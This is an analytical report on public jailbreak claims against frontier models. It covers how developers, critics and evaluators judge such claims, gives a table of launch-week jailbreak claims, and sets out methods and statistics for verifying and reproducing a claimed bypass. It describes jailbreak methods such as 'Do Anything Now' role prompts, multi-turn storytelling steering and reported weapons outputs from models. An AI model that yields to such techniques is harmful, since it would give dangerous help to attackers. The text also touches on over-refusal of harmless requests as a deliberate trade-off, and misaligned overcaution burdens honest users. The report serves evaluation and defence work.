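Anthropic set its standard for success in the post that launched Fable 5, before anyone had publicly claimed a jailbreak. It wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" for it to detect and stop before anyone uses them at scale. By this standard, a launch-week bypass is a serious failure only if it gives easy access to something dangerous and the company doesn't notice in time. Anthropic later compared jailbreaks to software vulnerabilities, which every program has, but conceded that software flaws are easier to find and patch.

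Developers combine several imperfect safeguards, an approach engineers call defence in depth, because they can't build a perfect one. An attacker has to get past every safeguard, and then do so again for each further step of the task, without drawing attention to the account. As an illustration, if three safeguards each missed one dangerous request in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, one dangerous request in a thousand would get past all three.

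The safeguards' mistakes probably overlap, because innocent-looking wording that gets a request past one safeguard may well get it past the others. The Amazon researchers' request for code repairs got past both the refusal training and the classifier, apparently for this reason. Layers still help, but by less than the multiplication implies.

Delay also helps the developer, because each blocked attempt leaves a record, and stored records can reveal an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic also wants its own staff and partners to find and fix major jailbreaks before criminals can use them.

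Anthropic expects most jailbreaks to be minor, meaning they work only on requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. It also expects some narrow jailbreaks that are harmful, and generally rates their severity as low to moderate because they let an attacker do only a specific dangerous thing. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, and said on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5. It classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor.

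Some of the better evidence for this view comes from a test by an outside partner, which the launch post doesn't name. The partner sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner applied any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Someone who copies a known technique from the internet would therefore probably fail to get such help with one message. The test provides much less evidence about a skilled attacker who invents a new method or works through a long conversation.

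The developers also make a policy argument. Gadget Review quotes Anthropic's warning that the government's standard, applied to the whole industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". If every system has some jailbreak, a rule disqualifying any system with a jailbreak would disqualify them all. However, the administration described a narrower request, saying it had asked Anthropic to fix one particular flaw.

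A company can call almost any public jailbreak minor after the event, so the developers' case means little unless they say beforehand what would count as serious. Anthropic has since partly done this. In its July list of what the classifiers should block, it says it would not want malicious actors to have a jailbreak that lets Fable 5 reliably find types of vulnerability that no other model can.

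Outsiders also have little way to check whether developers detect attacks quickly, because only the companies can see the usage records. In the GAO audit, one company suspended an investigator only after the testing had ended, which is a poor result for a defence that depends on catching people early.

### The evaluators: measure the jailbreak first

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards in partnership with the companies that build them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to 2025, states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, which seems to support the critics. But the effort required varied enormously. Some systems gave way to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours.

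These differences help explain why public evidence about jailbreaks seems so contradictory. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies says the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes on other harmful topics. The company had put its effort into biology. Its system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's safety tests, could therefore make the model look very secure while people on Twitter were posting toxic answers from it, without either the card or the posts being false. Davies thinks the progress is real but that defenders are "a long way from cracking it", because attackers keep improving too.

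Safeguards differ as much between companies as between topics. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58 but would probably need more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it found none. FAR.AI concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology", because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist.

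That contradicts Arms Cyber, which blames limits that all developers share, though each may be right about different attacks. FAR.AI built its attacks from known techniques, so its results show that a company can stop most known attacks if it spends enough, but not that any company can stop a determined expert with a new one. FAR.AI says its figures are optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

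AISI also warns that a model's compliance with forbidden requests may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice. This warning supports the developers' doubts about screenshots, but it applies equally to their own refusal rates, which show how often a model gives forbidden answers but don't measure the harm those answers could do.

AISI accepts part of Pliny's argument about open-source models. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so developers can't keep a dangerous ability behind safeguards forever. But strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay wide access to it, and AISI thinks governments and defenders can use the delay to prepare. Whether that makes safeguards worthwhile depends on how long the delay lasts and whether anyone uses it well.

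CNAS, the Washington think tank, draws a policy conclusion in its paper on the June dispute, without doing its own testing. It argues that jailbreaks "should be no surprise" and that a government should respond according to the risk each one poses. CNAS wants officials to reproduce a reported attack and variants of it, try it on other companies' models, and rate its severity. Their response could then range from asking for a patch to cutting off public access.

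Measurement takes time, however, and news coverage and government action may come first. The administration issued its June order the day after it learned of the Amazon finding. Outsiders also can't always use the results to check a claim about a particular product, because AISI doesn't name the models in its comparisons of attack times.

### Where the three groups agree

The groups often accept the same facts but emphasise different parts of them. Before Fable 5 came out, AISI jailbroke it in single-turn conversations within hours and, according to CNAS, extended the attack to longer tasks with software tools within days. A critic would stress how quickly AISI succeeded. In its launch post, Anthropic says AISI "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing window. An evaluator would ask how many kinds of request the attack worked on, and what a less expert team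 would have needed to find it.

Nobody in the debate claims that any current model is impossible to jailbreak, and all three groups accept that refusal training is not enough by itself. Anthropic says its strongest protections are the separate classifiers. The Latent Space hosts report that the hackers Pliny and John V place real security "at the system layer", outside the model, though the two probably don't mean more classifiers.

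There is also broad agreement that safeguards burden honest users. Anthropic acknowledges that blocking harmless requests frustrates users but defends this as a deliberate trade-off, and CNAS says developers often have to overcorrect this way to resist the strongest attacks. The disagreement is over whether the protection justifies the burden.

### The questions that divide them

Critics treat the pattern of launch-week claims as evidence in itself that safeguards are weak. That evidence would be strong if people produced serious, confirmed bypasses within days even for the best-defended models. If they found only minor bypasses in those models, the record would support the developers. But people rarely announce that they tried to jailbreak a model and failed, so the record may mostly reflect how much attention a launch gets from hackers and journalists. If claims appear equally fast however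 strong the safeguards are, the evaluators are right to give them little weight.

The strength of each reading also depends on whether the claims are true. If outsiders can usually confirm that the named model wrote the answer with its normal safeguards on, and can reproduce the result, the critics' case becomes much stronger. If the answers often come from a weaker fallback model, the developers' scepticism is fair. If a claimant publishes only screenshots and the company doesn't release its logs, there is little reason to trust either side, and the evaluators' demand for an independent test looks reasonable.

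A genuine answer may still be useless to an attacker. If jailbreaks regularly let people do things they couldn't do with a search engine or a weaker model, the developers lose their main argument. If they rarely do, the critics lose much of their argument about danger, but their complaint about honest users may get stronger, because blocking so many harmless requests is harder to justify. How much a jailbreak matters also depends on other companies' models. FAR.AI points out that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another, so bypassing a well-defended model matters less when a poorly defended one gives the same help. Evaluators would expect the amount of added help to vary by subject, which only controlled comparisons can establish.

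All three groups care how much a technique unlocks, but they measure it differently. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone use a model "as if its safeguards were not present". FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cybersecurity. A technique that met this threshold in cybersecurity but unlocked nothing in biology would be universal under FAR.AI's definition and arguably not under Anthropic's, so Anthropic's record of no universal jailbreaks depends partly on its definition. If people often found broad techniques soon after launch, that would favour the critics. If most techniques stop working when the request changes, the developers are right to call them narrow. If the verdict on a technique changes with the definition, the evaluators have the better case, since people would first need to agree on a test.

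AIM Intelligence's argument that safeguards are falling behind depends most on whether they are getting harder to break. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks, found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Developers can point to this decline. Critics can reply that 11 still worked, and that this is a minimum because the June suspension cut the testing short. Evaluators would add that results for three models from one company aren't evidence about the rest of the industry. It would support the developers if safeguards at several companies took steadily more effort to break, with new attacks as well as old ones. The critics are right if the effort stays flat or falls, and the evaluators are right if it rises only for some companies or topics.

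The groups also disagree about who should judge jailbreaks. Pliny and John V want the data from jailbreak tests published openly. Pliny declined to enter a $30,000 challenge that Anthropic ran, and the Latent Space hosts list interface bugs, faulty judging and changing success criteria among the complaints about it. When some of the best-known attackers refuse to enter a contest, its results are weaker evidence that nobody can break the system. Anthropic wants companies to assess jailbreaks on a shared scale and notify the government of significant ones. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the assessments, but Gadget Review reports that officials say they can't staff a permanent jailbreak-hunting operation for every commercial AI product.

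Some politicians don't trust the administration to be neutral either. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns" had driven the action against Anthropic. He wants Congress to set rules for testing and approving the most advanced models. If independent retests usually confirmed companies' own severity ratings, developers could reasonably keep doing most of the assessment. If retests showed that companies regularly play down serious jailbreaks, the critics' distrust would be justified. The evaluators' case for an outside judge would be strongest if both companies and claimants often got the severity wrong.

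## How often launches are followed by jailbreak claims, and what the record measures

After several of the best-known model launches of 2025 and 2026, somebody announced a jailbreak almost at once. Critics who think safeguards fail within days rely on this pattern, but the short times in the headlines depend on much besides the strength of the safeguards.

The pattern goes back to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. By December, Reddit users were sharing "Do Anything Now", a prompt that told the chatbot to play a character without rules. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and Wired reports that the security researcher Alex Polyakov bypassed its safeguards in a couple of hours. After GPT-4o came out in May 2024, Pliny the Liberator published a prompt that anyone could paste into ChatGPT. VentureBeat, which interviewed Pliny, reports that the prompt worked until OpenAI patched it.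 The prompt got the model to write explicit lyrics and attempt diagnoses from X-ray images, which are much less dangerous than help with a weapon.

### Fourteen launches since July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Two days later NeuralTrust, a firm that sells security for AI systems, published a jailbreak that combined two known ways of steering a long conversation toward a forbidden subject. It reported that the method worked in 67% of attempts to get instructions for a Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and NeuralTrust announced a variation based on storytelling the next day.

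OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, two days before GPT-5. Pliny announced on 6 August that they were "liberated", listing "Meth, Molotov, VX, malware" (VX is a nerve agent). According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI had tested the models and found them about as resistant to jailbreaks as its o4-mini model. The company had also opened a $500,000 contest for people who found new risks, but Pliny posted the result publicly instead of submitting it. The jailbreak probably gave attackers little new ability, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests.

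The table lists these launches alongside eleven later ones. Where it has "None found", someone may still have made a claim, because many claims appear only on X or in a Discord channel. The label is stronger evidence that nobody made a claim in the cases of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, where searches for one by Pliny found nothing, than in those of Grok 4.5, Claude Opus 5.5 or Muse Wonder, where there is less of a record to check.

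| Model | Released | Time to first public claim | Claimant | Evidence shown | Independent confirmation | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 2 days | NeuralTrust | Conversation excerpts, success rates | None found | None found |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | 1 day | Pliny | Post on X with an image | None found | None found |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 1 day | NeuralTrust | Conversation excerpts | None found | None found |
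| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | Unclear; "under five minutes" of work | AIM Intelligence | Description in a press release | None cited | None cited |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 6 February 2026 | 30 minutes claimed; announced after 5 days | AIM Intelligence | Description in a press release | None cited | None cited |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | First half of 2026 | Not timed from launch; 6 hours of expert work | UK AISI | Official test finding | The claimant is independent; nobody outside verified the fix | Says it fixed the problem |
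| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 1 day | Pliny | Screenshots | None found | Disputed the claim |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026, to the public | "Within hours", probably of testing | UK AISI | Official test finding | The claimant is independent | None found |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Mid-2026 | None found | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July 2026 | Same day, but about all models | Pliny | Technique withheld | None found | None found |
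| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026, limited at first | None found | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September 2026 | None found | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026, limited at first | None found | – | – | – | – |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | October 2026 | None found | – | – | – | – |

For five of the fourteen, someone outside government publicly claimed a jailbreak of that particular model within a week of its release. The count rises to six if Pliny's claim about "all models", made on the day Opus 5 launched, included Opus 5. None of the six claims has any known independent confirmation.

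The two AISI findings are different because they come from official tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that, with six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that would have opened up the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its external testers confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI found the jailbreak independently but couldn't properly test the final version, so the evidence for the fix comes from OpenAI's account. In July, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol "within hours". This probably means hours of testing, since AISI usually states its results that way.

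There are no known jailbreak claims against the four newest models, and limited access may be part of the reason for two of them. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations before ordinary subscribers. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cyber defenders first, and Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that they are getting a version without cyber guardrails. These defenders therefore have no cyber guardrails to jailbreak, and everyone else has to wait for access.

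Lack of interest is a poor explanation for the absence of jailbreak headlines about Astra. Hackers had plenty of notice, because OpenAI had paused the model a month earlier for triggering safety protocols, as *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports. Better safeguards may be the reason. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges, based on offline tests and internal and external attacks. That claim still needs outside confirmation, which a few weeks without a headline don't provide. Google's model card for Argon is even less informative. It summarises the red-team results by saying that they "satisfied required launch thresholds", which thezvi notes with some discomfort in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

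### AIM Intelligence's thirty minutes and five minutes

The two shortest times in the table come from AIM Intelligence's press release of 11 February 2026. The firm says Claude Opus 4.6 gave detailed instructions for making sarin gas and smallpox virus. Later in the release, it describes step-by-step guidance on anthrax and smallpox, and says the answers went beyond abstract discussion or history. If this is accurate, it was a serious failure. Anthropic has run classifiers against biological-weapons requests on its flagship Opus models since May 2025, so the attack would have bypassed those classifiers as well as the model's refusal training.

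The firm blames Opus 4.6's greater willingness to answer questions about AI safety research, which Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card. An attacker who had read the card would have known to target this willingness before writing any prompts, and it isn't clear whether the half hour includes time spent reading the card.

It isn't clear what the half hour measures. The headline, "Bypassed in 30 Minutes", suggests the length of the work, while the phrase "in just 30 minutes following its release" in the first sentence suggests the time since launch. Both would be true if the team had its prompts ready and started at launch.

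The claim about Gemini 3 Pro takes up only two sentences of the press release. AIM Intelligence says it neutralised the model's filters in under five minutes, and that it reported this in "recent weeks". Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, twelve weeks before the press release, so the five minutes are almost certainly time spent on the jailbreak, not time since launch. To show how badly the model had failed, the team got it to write a satirical presentation about itself called "Jailbroken Fool Gemini 3". The presentation isn't dangerous, and the firm doesn't describe any harmful material from Gemini in the press release.

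The firm didn't publish a transcript, the number of attempts or a success rate for either model. It names no outside expert who checked the answers, and doesn't mention warning Anthropic or Google beforehand. It was right to keep weapons instructions out of a press release, but it could have reported how many attempts failed without helping anyone build a weapon. It could also have had a biologist read the smallpox answer in private.

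The firm has relevant expertise and lists nine peer-reviewed papers at leading conferences. Its clients include OpenAI, which competes with both companies whose models the firm says it broke. The bypasses are plausible, since other skilled teams have jailbroken comparable models. The times reported in the headline are much less certain.

### Pliny's withheld technique

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The same day, Pliny claimed to have a jailbreak technique that works on all models, but withheld it. A claim like this is almost impossible to refute because nobody else can test the technique.

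The July claim that a technique "works on all models" could describe something fairly ordinary, like the method Pliny used on Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, that method affects nearly all language models but not their classifiers, so a similar one would not threaten the main protection against weapons requests. A technique that also got past every company's classifiers would be far more serious. It would matter most for Fable 5, which had been back online for just over three weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the new model as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

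Pliny had a good reason to withhold the technique if it was that powerful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that criminals could use a strong jailbreak posted on social media to extract dangerous information before companies fix the vulnerability. Pliny also had a selfish reason, because a secret technique may still work at the next launch, whereas OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt after Pliny published it.

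By mid-October 2026, there was no publicly known demonstration of the July technique, outside confirmation or acknowledgement from a developer. Pliny was still active. In an October roundup, thezvi quotes Pliny's account of having Claude Opus 5.5 work on unsolved puzzles every day. The model solved two challenges based on old cipher machines. Pliny emailed the solutions to the puzzles' author, Jean-François Bouchaudy, who checked both and listed Pliny as the first solver. Nobody is known to have had the same chance to check the July technique.

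The silence doesn't show that the claim was false, since Pliny may have reported the technique privately, and some reporting programmes forbid participants to discuss their submissions. But Anthropic's channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 was already open in July, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as unusually generous. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once the timing is agreed, and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. The channel doesn't pay, which may have put Pliny off, but it would have suited a technique that worked on every company's models, at least for cybersecurity. Until Pliny or a developer says more, the July post is evidence of little beyond what Pliny claimed.

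### What "within hours" leaves out

Counting the days from a model's release leaves out work done earlier. NeuralTrust had published one of its two Grok 4 methods in June 2025, a few weeks before Grok 4 was released, and Microsoft researchers had described the other in 2024. NeuralTrust spent the two days applying these existing methods to Grok 4 and writing up the result. 0DIN likewise had a catalogue of known jailbreaks ready when Fable 5 came out, and some of them worked on the first day. A jailbreak on day one may therefore represent months of work, and an attacker starting from nothing would need much longer. Developers might still reasonably worry that old methods carry over to new models.

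The number of people trying also affects how soon a model is first jailbroken. Suppose one skilled attacker needs T hours on average to break a model, with the same chance of success in every hour. If N equally skilled attackers work separately, the first success comes after T/N hours on average. If AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 were typical of an expert team, ten such teams would produce a first jailbreak in about 36 minutes on average. Twenty-eight teams, matching the number of members Latent Space reports for Pliny's hacker collective BT6, would need about 13 minutes.

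Real attackers vary in skill and share ideas, so these figures are only illustrative. They show that the first jailbreak can come sooner even as safeguards improve. If a company made its model twice as hard to break but three times as many people attacked it, the first jailbreak would take two-thirds as long.

People who post jailbreak claims also choose the subject, and some subjects are much easier than others. NeuralTrust's success rates against Grok 4 ranged from 30% for a toxin to 67% for a Molotov cocktail. AISI also succeeded much faster outside biology. Someone who wants a quick result can try a dozen subjects and post whichever one works. The post will be accurate, but readers may assume that the model would have been just as helpful on the others.

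Failed jailbreak attempts almost never appear in the public record. If two teams announce a jailbreak of a new model, the record looks the same whether two teams tried or two hundred did, though the safeguards would be poor in the first case and rather good in the second. Only the company has records from which it could estimate how many people tried.

News coverage then favours claims made at launch. The model's name is in the headlines that week, so a jailbreak gets more attention than it would probably get four months later. Claimants know this, so someone who finds a technique in the spring has a good reason to save it for a summer release, which makes the summer model look unusually fragile. The table has the same bias, because a search that begins with launch dates mostly finds claims made near launches.

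Coverage also tends to leave out doubts about a claim. In June, SecurityWeek presented Pliny's Fable 5 jailbreak as disputed, but later that month Schneier stated the bypass as fact. He may have been right, especially if he was referring to the Amazon finding. But someone who counts such posts as separate evidence will count the same event several times and won't learn that it was disputed.

Public attention is also a poor guide to which models are easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI estimated that Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than Fable 5, but the famous launch-week claim was about Fable 5, and no such claim about Grok 4.5 is easy to find. Fable 5 was more newsworthy partly because Anthropic had described its underlying model as dangerous and its safeguards as strong, a reputation that gives hackers more to gain from breaking a model.

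### The jailbreaks that stay private

The effects described so far make safeguards look weaker than they are, but private reporting makes them look stronger because it keeps some of the most serious jailbreaks out of the public record.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the choice facing researchers who find a jailbreak that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They can join a bounty programme at OpenAI or Anthropic, which requires signing a non-disclosure agreement, or publish on X, as many do. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Someone with a mild but eye-catching result loses little by posting it, but a careful person with a dangerous one has good reason to stay quiet. The public record therefore probably contains too many mild results and too few dangerous ones.

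Other companies make it difficult to report jailbreaks even privately. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, attaching redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. If his account is right, this finding was more serious than most of those posted in launch weeks, but it did not become public until he wrote about it in August 2026.

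Malicious users have no reason to announce their jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. Such cases become public when investigators or former members talk about them, which may be long after the launch. This is one reason the number of public jailbreak claims in launch week is weak evidence of whether a model is safe.

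### Which part of the pattern holds up

The best-supported claim is that skilled people can jailbreak leading models. The main evidence is AISI's unbroken record of jailbreaking the models it tests, which Davies says draws on two years of work with most of the major developers. His team counted a jailbreak as a success only if it reliably produced accurate, harmful information across the many exchanges that a harmful project would need. AISI's later findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol extend that record into 2026. AISI set out to test particular models and would have learned something from failure too, so this evidence doesn't depend on which jailbreaks people chose to post.

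AISI's testers are experts who often have the developer's cooperation. Their record shows that jailbreaks exist for these models, not that an ordinary user could find one. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol using known techniques, while AISI's specialists made quick progress against both.

There is also fairly good evidence that a famous, openly available model will attract a public jailbreak claim within about a week. Leaving out Astra and Argon, which most people couldn't use at first, five or six of the other twelve models in the table did. The true share is probably higher, since claims that stayed on social media are easy to miss. This pattern mainly reflects how hackers, security firms and journalists behave, and it would probably continue even if safeguards became several times stronger.

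Selection distorts the reported speeds most. "Thirty minutes" and "within hours" describe the fastest success among an unknown number of attempts, often with methods prepared in advance and on subjects the attacker chose. Even an honest claimant can't correct for this, because no claimant knows how many others tried and failed. The six hours for GPT-5.5 are a better measurement, since they show how much expert work one team needed to reach a stated goal. A comparison over time would require a team of similar skill to attack each new model for the same number of hours, with the same list of forbidden requests, and to publish its failures as well as its successes.

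## Did it happen? Authenticating and reproducing a claim

None of the six launch-week claims that outsiders made against recent models is known to have been independently confirmed. The claimants published too little for that, but with the prompt and a full transcript, a patient reporter with an ordinary account could do much of the checking. The tester has to establish that the named model wrote the answer with its normal safeguards on, and that it did so because of the technique. The checks below run from quick to slow, so that a tester can rule out the wrong model before repeating an attack 200 times.

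### Which model answered

The tester should first write down the exact name of the model, the product, and the date and time of the conversation. A brand name such as ChatGPT isn't enough, because one product can run several models and switch between them.

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) shows how much it can matter which model was tested. Its reporters tried one jailbreak prompt on several OpenAI models. GPT-5, then the flagship in ChatGPT, refused all 20 times, while the prompt worked on GPT-5-mini 49% of the time. ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5-mini when they reached a usage limit, which was 10 messages in five hours for free users. A free user who had passed that limit could have jailbroken GPT-5-mini and believed it was GPT-5.

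Claude's apps label answers that came from a fallback model, so a transcript of a Fable 5 jailbreak should include any such label. These labels might have helped settle which of Pliny's screenshots came from Fable 5. An API normally returns a model name with each answer, so people who use one should save the raw record. Asking the chatbot what it is doesn't help much, because models often get their own names wrong.

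A label shows only what the company chooses to disclose. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* cites a passage in Fable 5's system card saying that Anthropic planned to degrade answers to prompts that seemed to target the development of frontier language models. Anthropic said the change "will not be visible to the user". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company dropped the policy on 10 June, the day after launch. The policy concerned AI research, not weapons, but for about a day some Fable 5 users could not have known that a safeguard had altered their answers.

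Results from resellers need particular care. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found undisclosed model substitutions and different safety behaviour. It cautions that a service can pass its identity tests and still not be authentic. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines a similar problem at gateways, which offer many companies' models through one connection and may send some requests to a weaker model.

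If a service substitutes another model only some of the time, no single response will reveal it. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a statistical test that looks for answers the advertised model would be unlikely to write. When a provider swapped a tenth of its answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms at or below 6.9%. The experiments used open-weight models, so they don't show that the method would work on Claude or GPT. It is easier for a reporter to rerun the prompt through the developer's own app or API.

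### The account and its settings

The same model can give different results in an app and through an API. The app adds the company's system prompt, and perhaps the user's saved instructions and memories of earlier chats. API users write their own system prompt and can often set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The tester should record all of this, along with any enabled tools and any special access, such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue.

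Temperature can change whether a model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful requests, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests it handled differently from run to run rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely word, results can vary because of tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic or mistakes by the AI judge that reads the answers.

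### The whole conversation

A screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking the picture. Even an unedited screenshot can mislead if it is cropped. The missing part might show that the user pasted in the dangerous text and asked the model to translate it, or that the model's output labeled the chemistry as invented for a story.

In a conversation described in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), ChatGPT declined to model how biological material such as seeds, pollen or spores would disperse, saying the result would be too easy to repurpose for harm. It then modelled pollen spreading over a large city. A screenshot could show a working safeguard or a failed one, depending on which part of the conversation it included.

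A reporter should ask for the complete conversation, including failed attempts. Some services let users share a conversation through a link on the company's own website, which is much harder to fake than a screenshot. A screen recording that starts at the login page is also good evidence. API records are better still if they include each request's ID, because the company can look up the ID in its own records.

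Claimants sometimes have a good reason not to publish a transcript, but they can still show it to a reporter or an expert in private. If they won't, nobody can authenticate the claim, whatever the claimant's reputation.

### The same request without the jailbreak

The next check is to make the same request in plain words, without the jailbreak. If the model answers, the jailbreak wasn't needed. The evaluation firm Vals asked Claude Opus 5.5 to mark targets near a school in Minab, with and without a video-game story, and the model picked out the school about as often either way.

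Researchers sometimes neglect this check too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods that used 160 supposedly forbidden requests. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Without any jailbreak, 31% to 52% of the requests had succeeded on the first attempt, depending on the model, so a technique that scored 60% might have added very little.

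The plain request also needs as many attempts as the jailbreak got. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests, in plain words, 50 times to Meta's Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in the original comparison. At a very high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. That nearly matches the best jailbreak in the original study, which scored 88% on the same model, as measured by a slightly different judge. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%.

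In a similar experiment, reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, each 100 times, at an ordinary temperature. Every request got at least one response without a standard refusal phrase, but an AI judge with stricter criteria counted only half of the requests as successes. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about today's Claude or GPT models. But on any model, a tester who compares 50 jailbreak attempts with one plain attempt can't tell whether a success came from the jailbreak or from the extra attempts.

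### A second person and a fresh account

Next, somebody with no stake in the claim should try the technique from a new account. This removes the claimant's saved instructions, memories and special permissions, and makes fraud much less likely. The second tester needs the exact prompt and settings, and should decide beforehand how many attempts to make and what counts as success. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to stop at the first good result or accept a vague answer after repeated refusals.

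Other testers can usually reproduce well-documented attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published methods and got success rates within 5.7 percentage points of the reported ones on average. A launch-week post with a few screenshots gives testers far less information about how to repeat the attack.

### What repetition shows

Because a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, a single success or failure is weak evidence. If a technique has the same chance p of working on every try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

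If a jailbreak technique works on 1% of tries, a single try will almost certainly fail, but 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success, and 200 tries about 87%. Someone who tries 200 times and posts the one answer that worked has shown that the model can produce it. The technique still fails 99 times in 100, but readers will probably assume it works every time.

If the claimant reports one try and one success, the exact 95% confidence interval for the technique's true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The interval excludes rates below 2.5% because a single try would be very unlikely to succeed at those rates. It can't exclude any high rate, because a technique that always worked would also have succeeded once. The calculation assumes there was only one try. If the claimant made other tries and left them out, the lower limit of 2.5% no longer holds.

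Failed replications need the same caution. If a technique worked 10% of the time, 30 failures in a row would happen with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so 30 straight failures are reasonable evidence that the rate is below about 10%. They don't rule out a rate of 5%, which would produce 30 straight failures in about one test out of five. The table shows how many tries a second tester needs for a good chance of seeing the technique work at least once.

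| True success rate per try | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

NeuralTrust reported a 30% success rate when it asked Grok 4 about a toxin, so nine good-faith attempts to reproduce the result would have been a fair test of that figure. AIM Intelligence gave no success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, so failed attempts, however many, would not contradict its press release.

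The formula can mislead when some requests are much harder than others. If a technique always works on half the requests in a list and never on the other half, its average success rate is 50%, and the formula gives a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten tries. But repeating a request from the hard half would never help. Real models are somewhere in between. On Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 68% of requests got the same treatment in all 20 runs. Reporting results for each request is therefore more informative than pooling them.

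Success rates from different studies may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods on a Llama 2 model. The first method could generate 392 responses to each request and needed only one success, while the second got a single response. Even a 1% chance per try gives about a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so the reported rates don't show which method was better.

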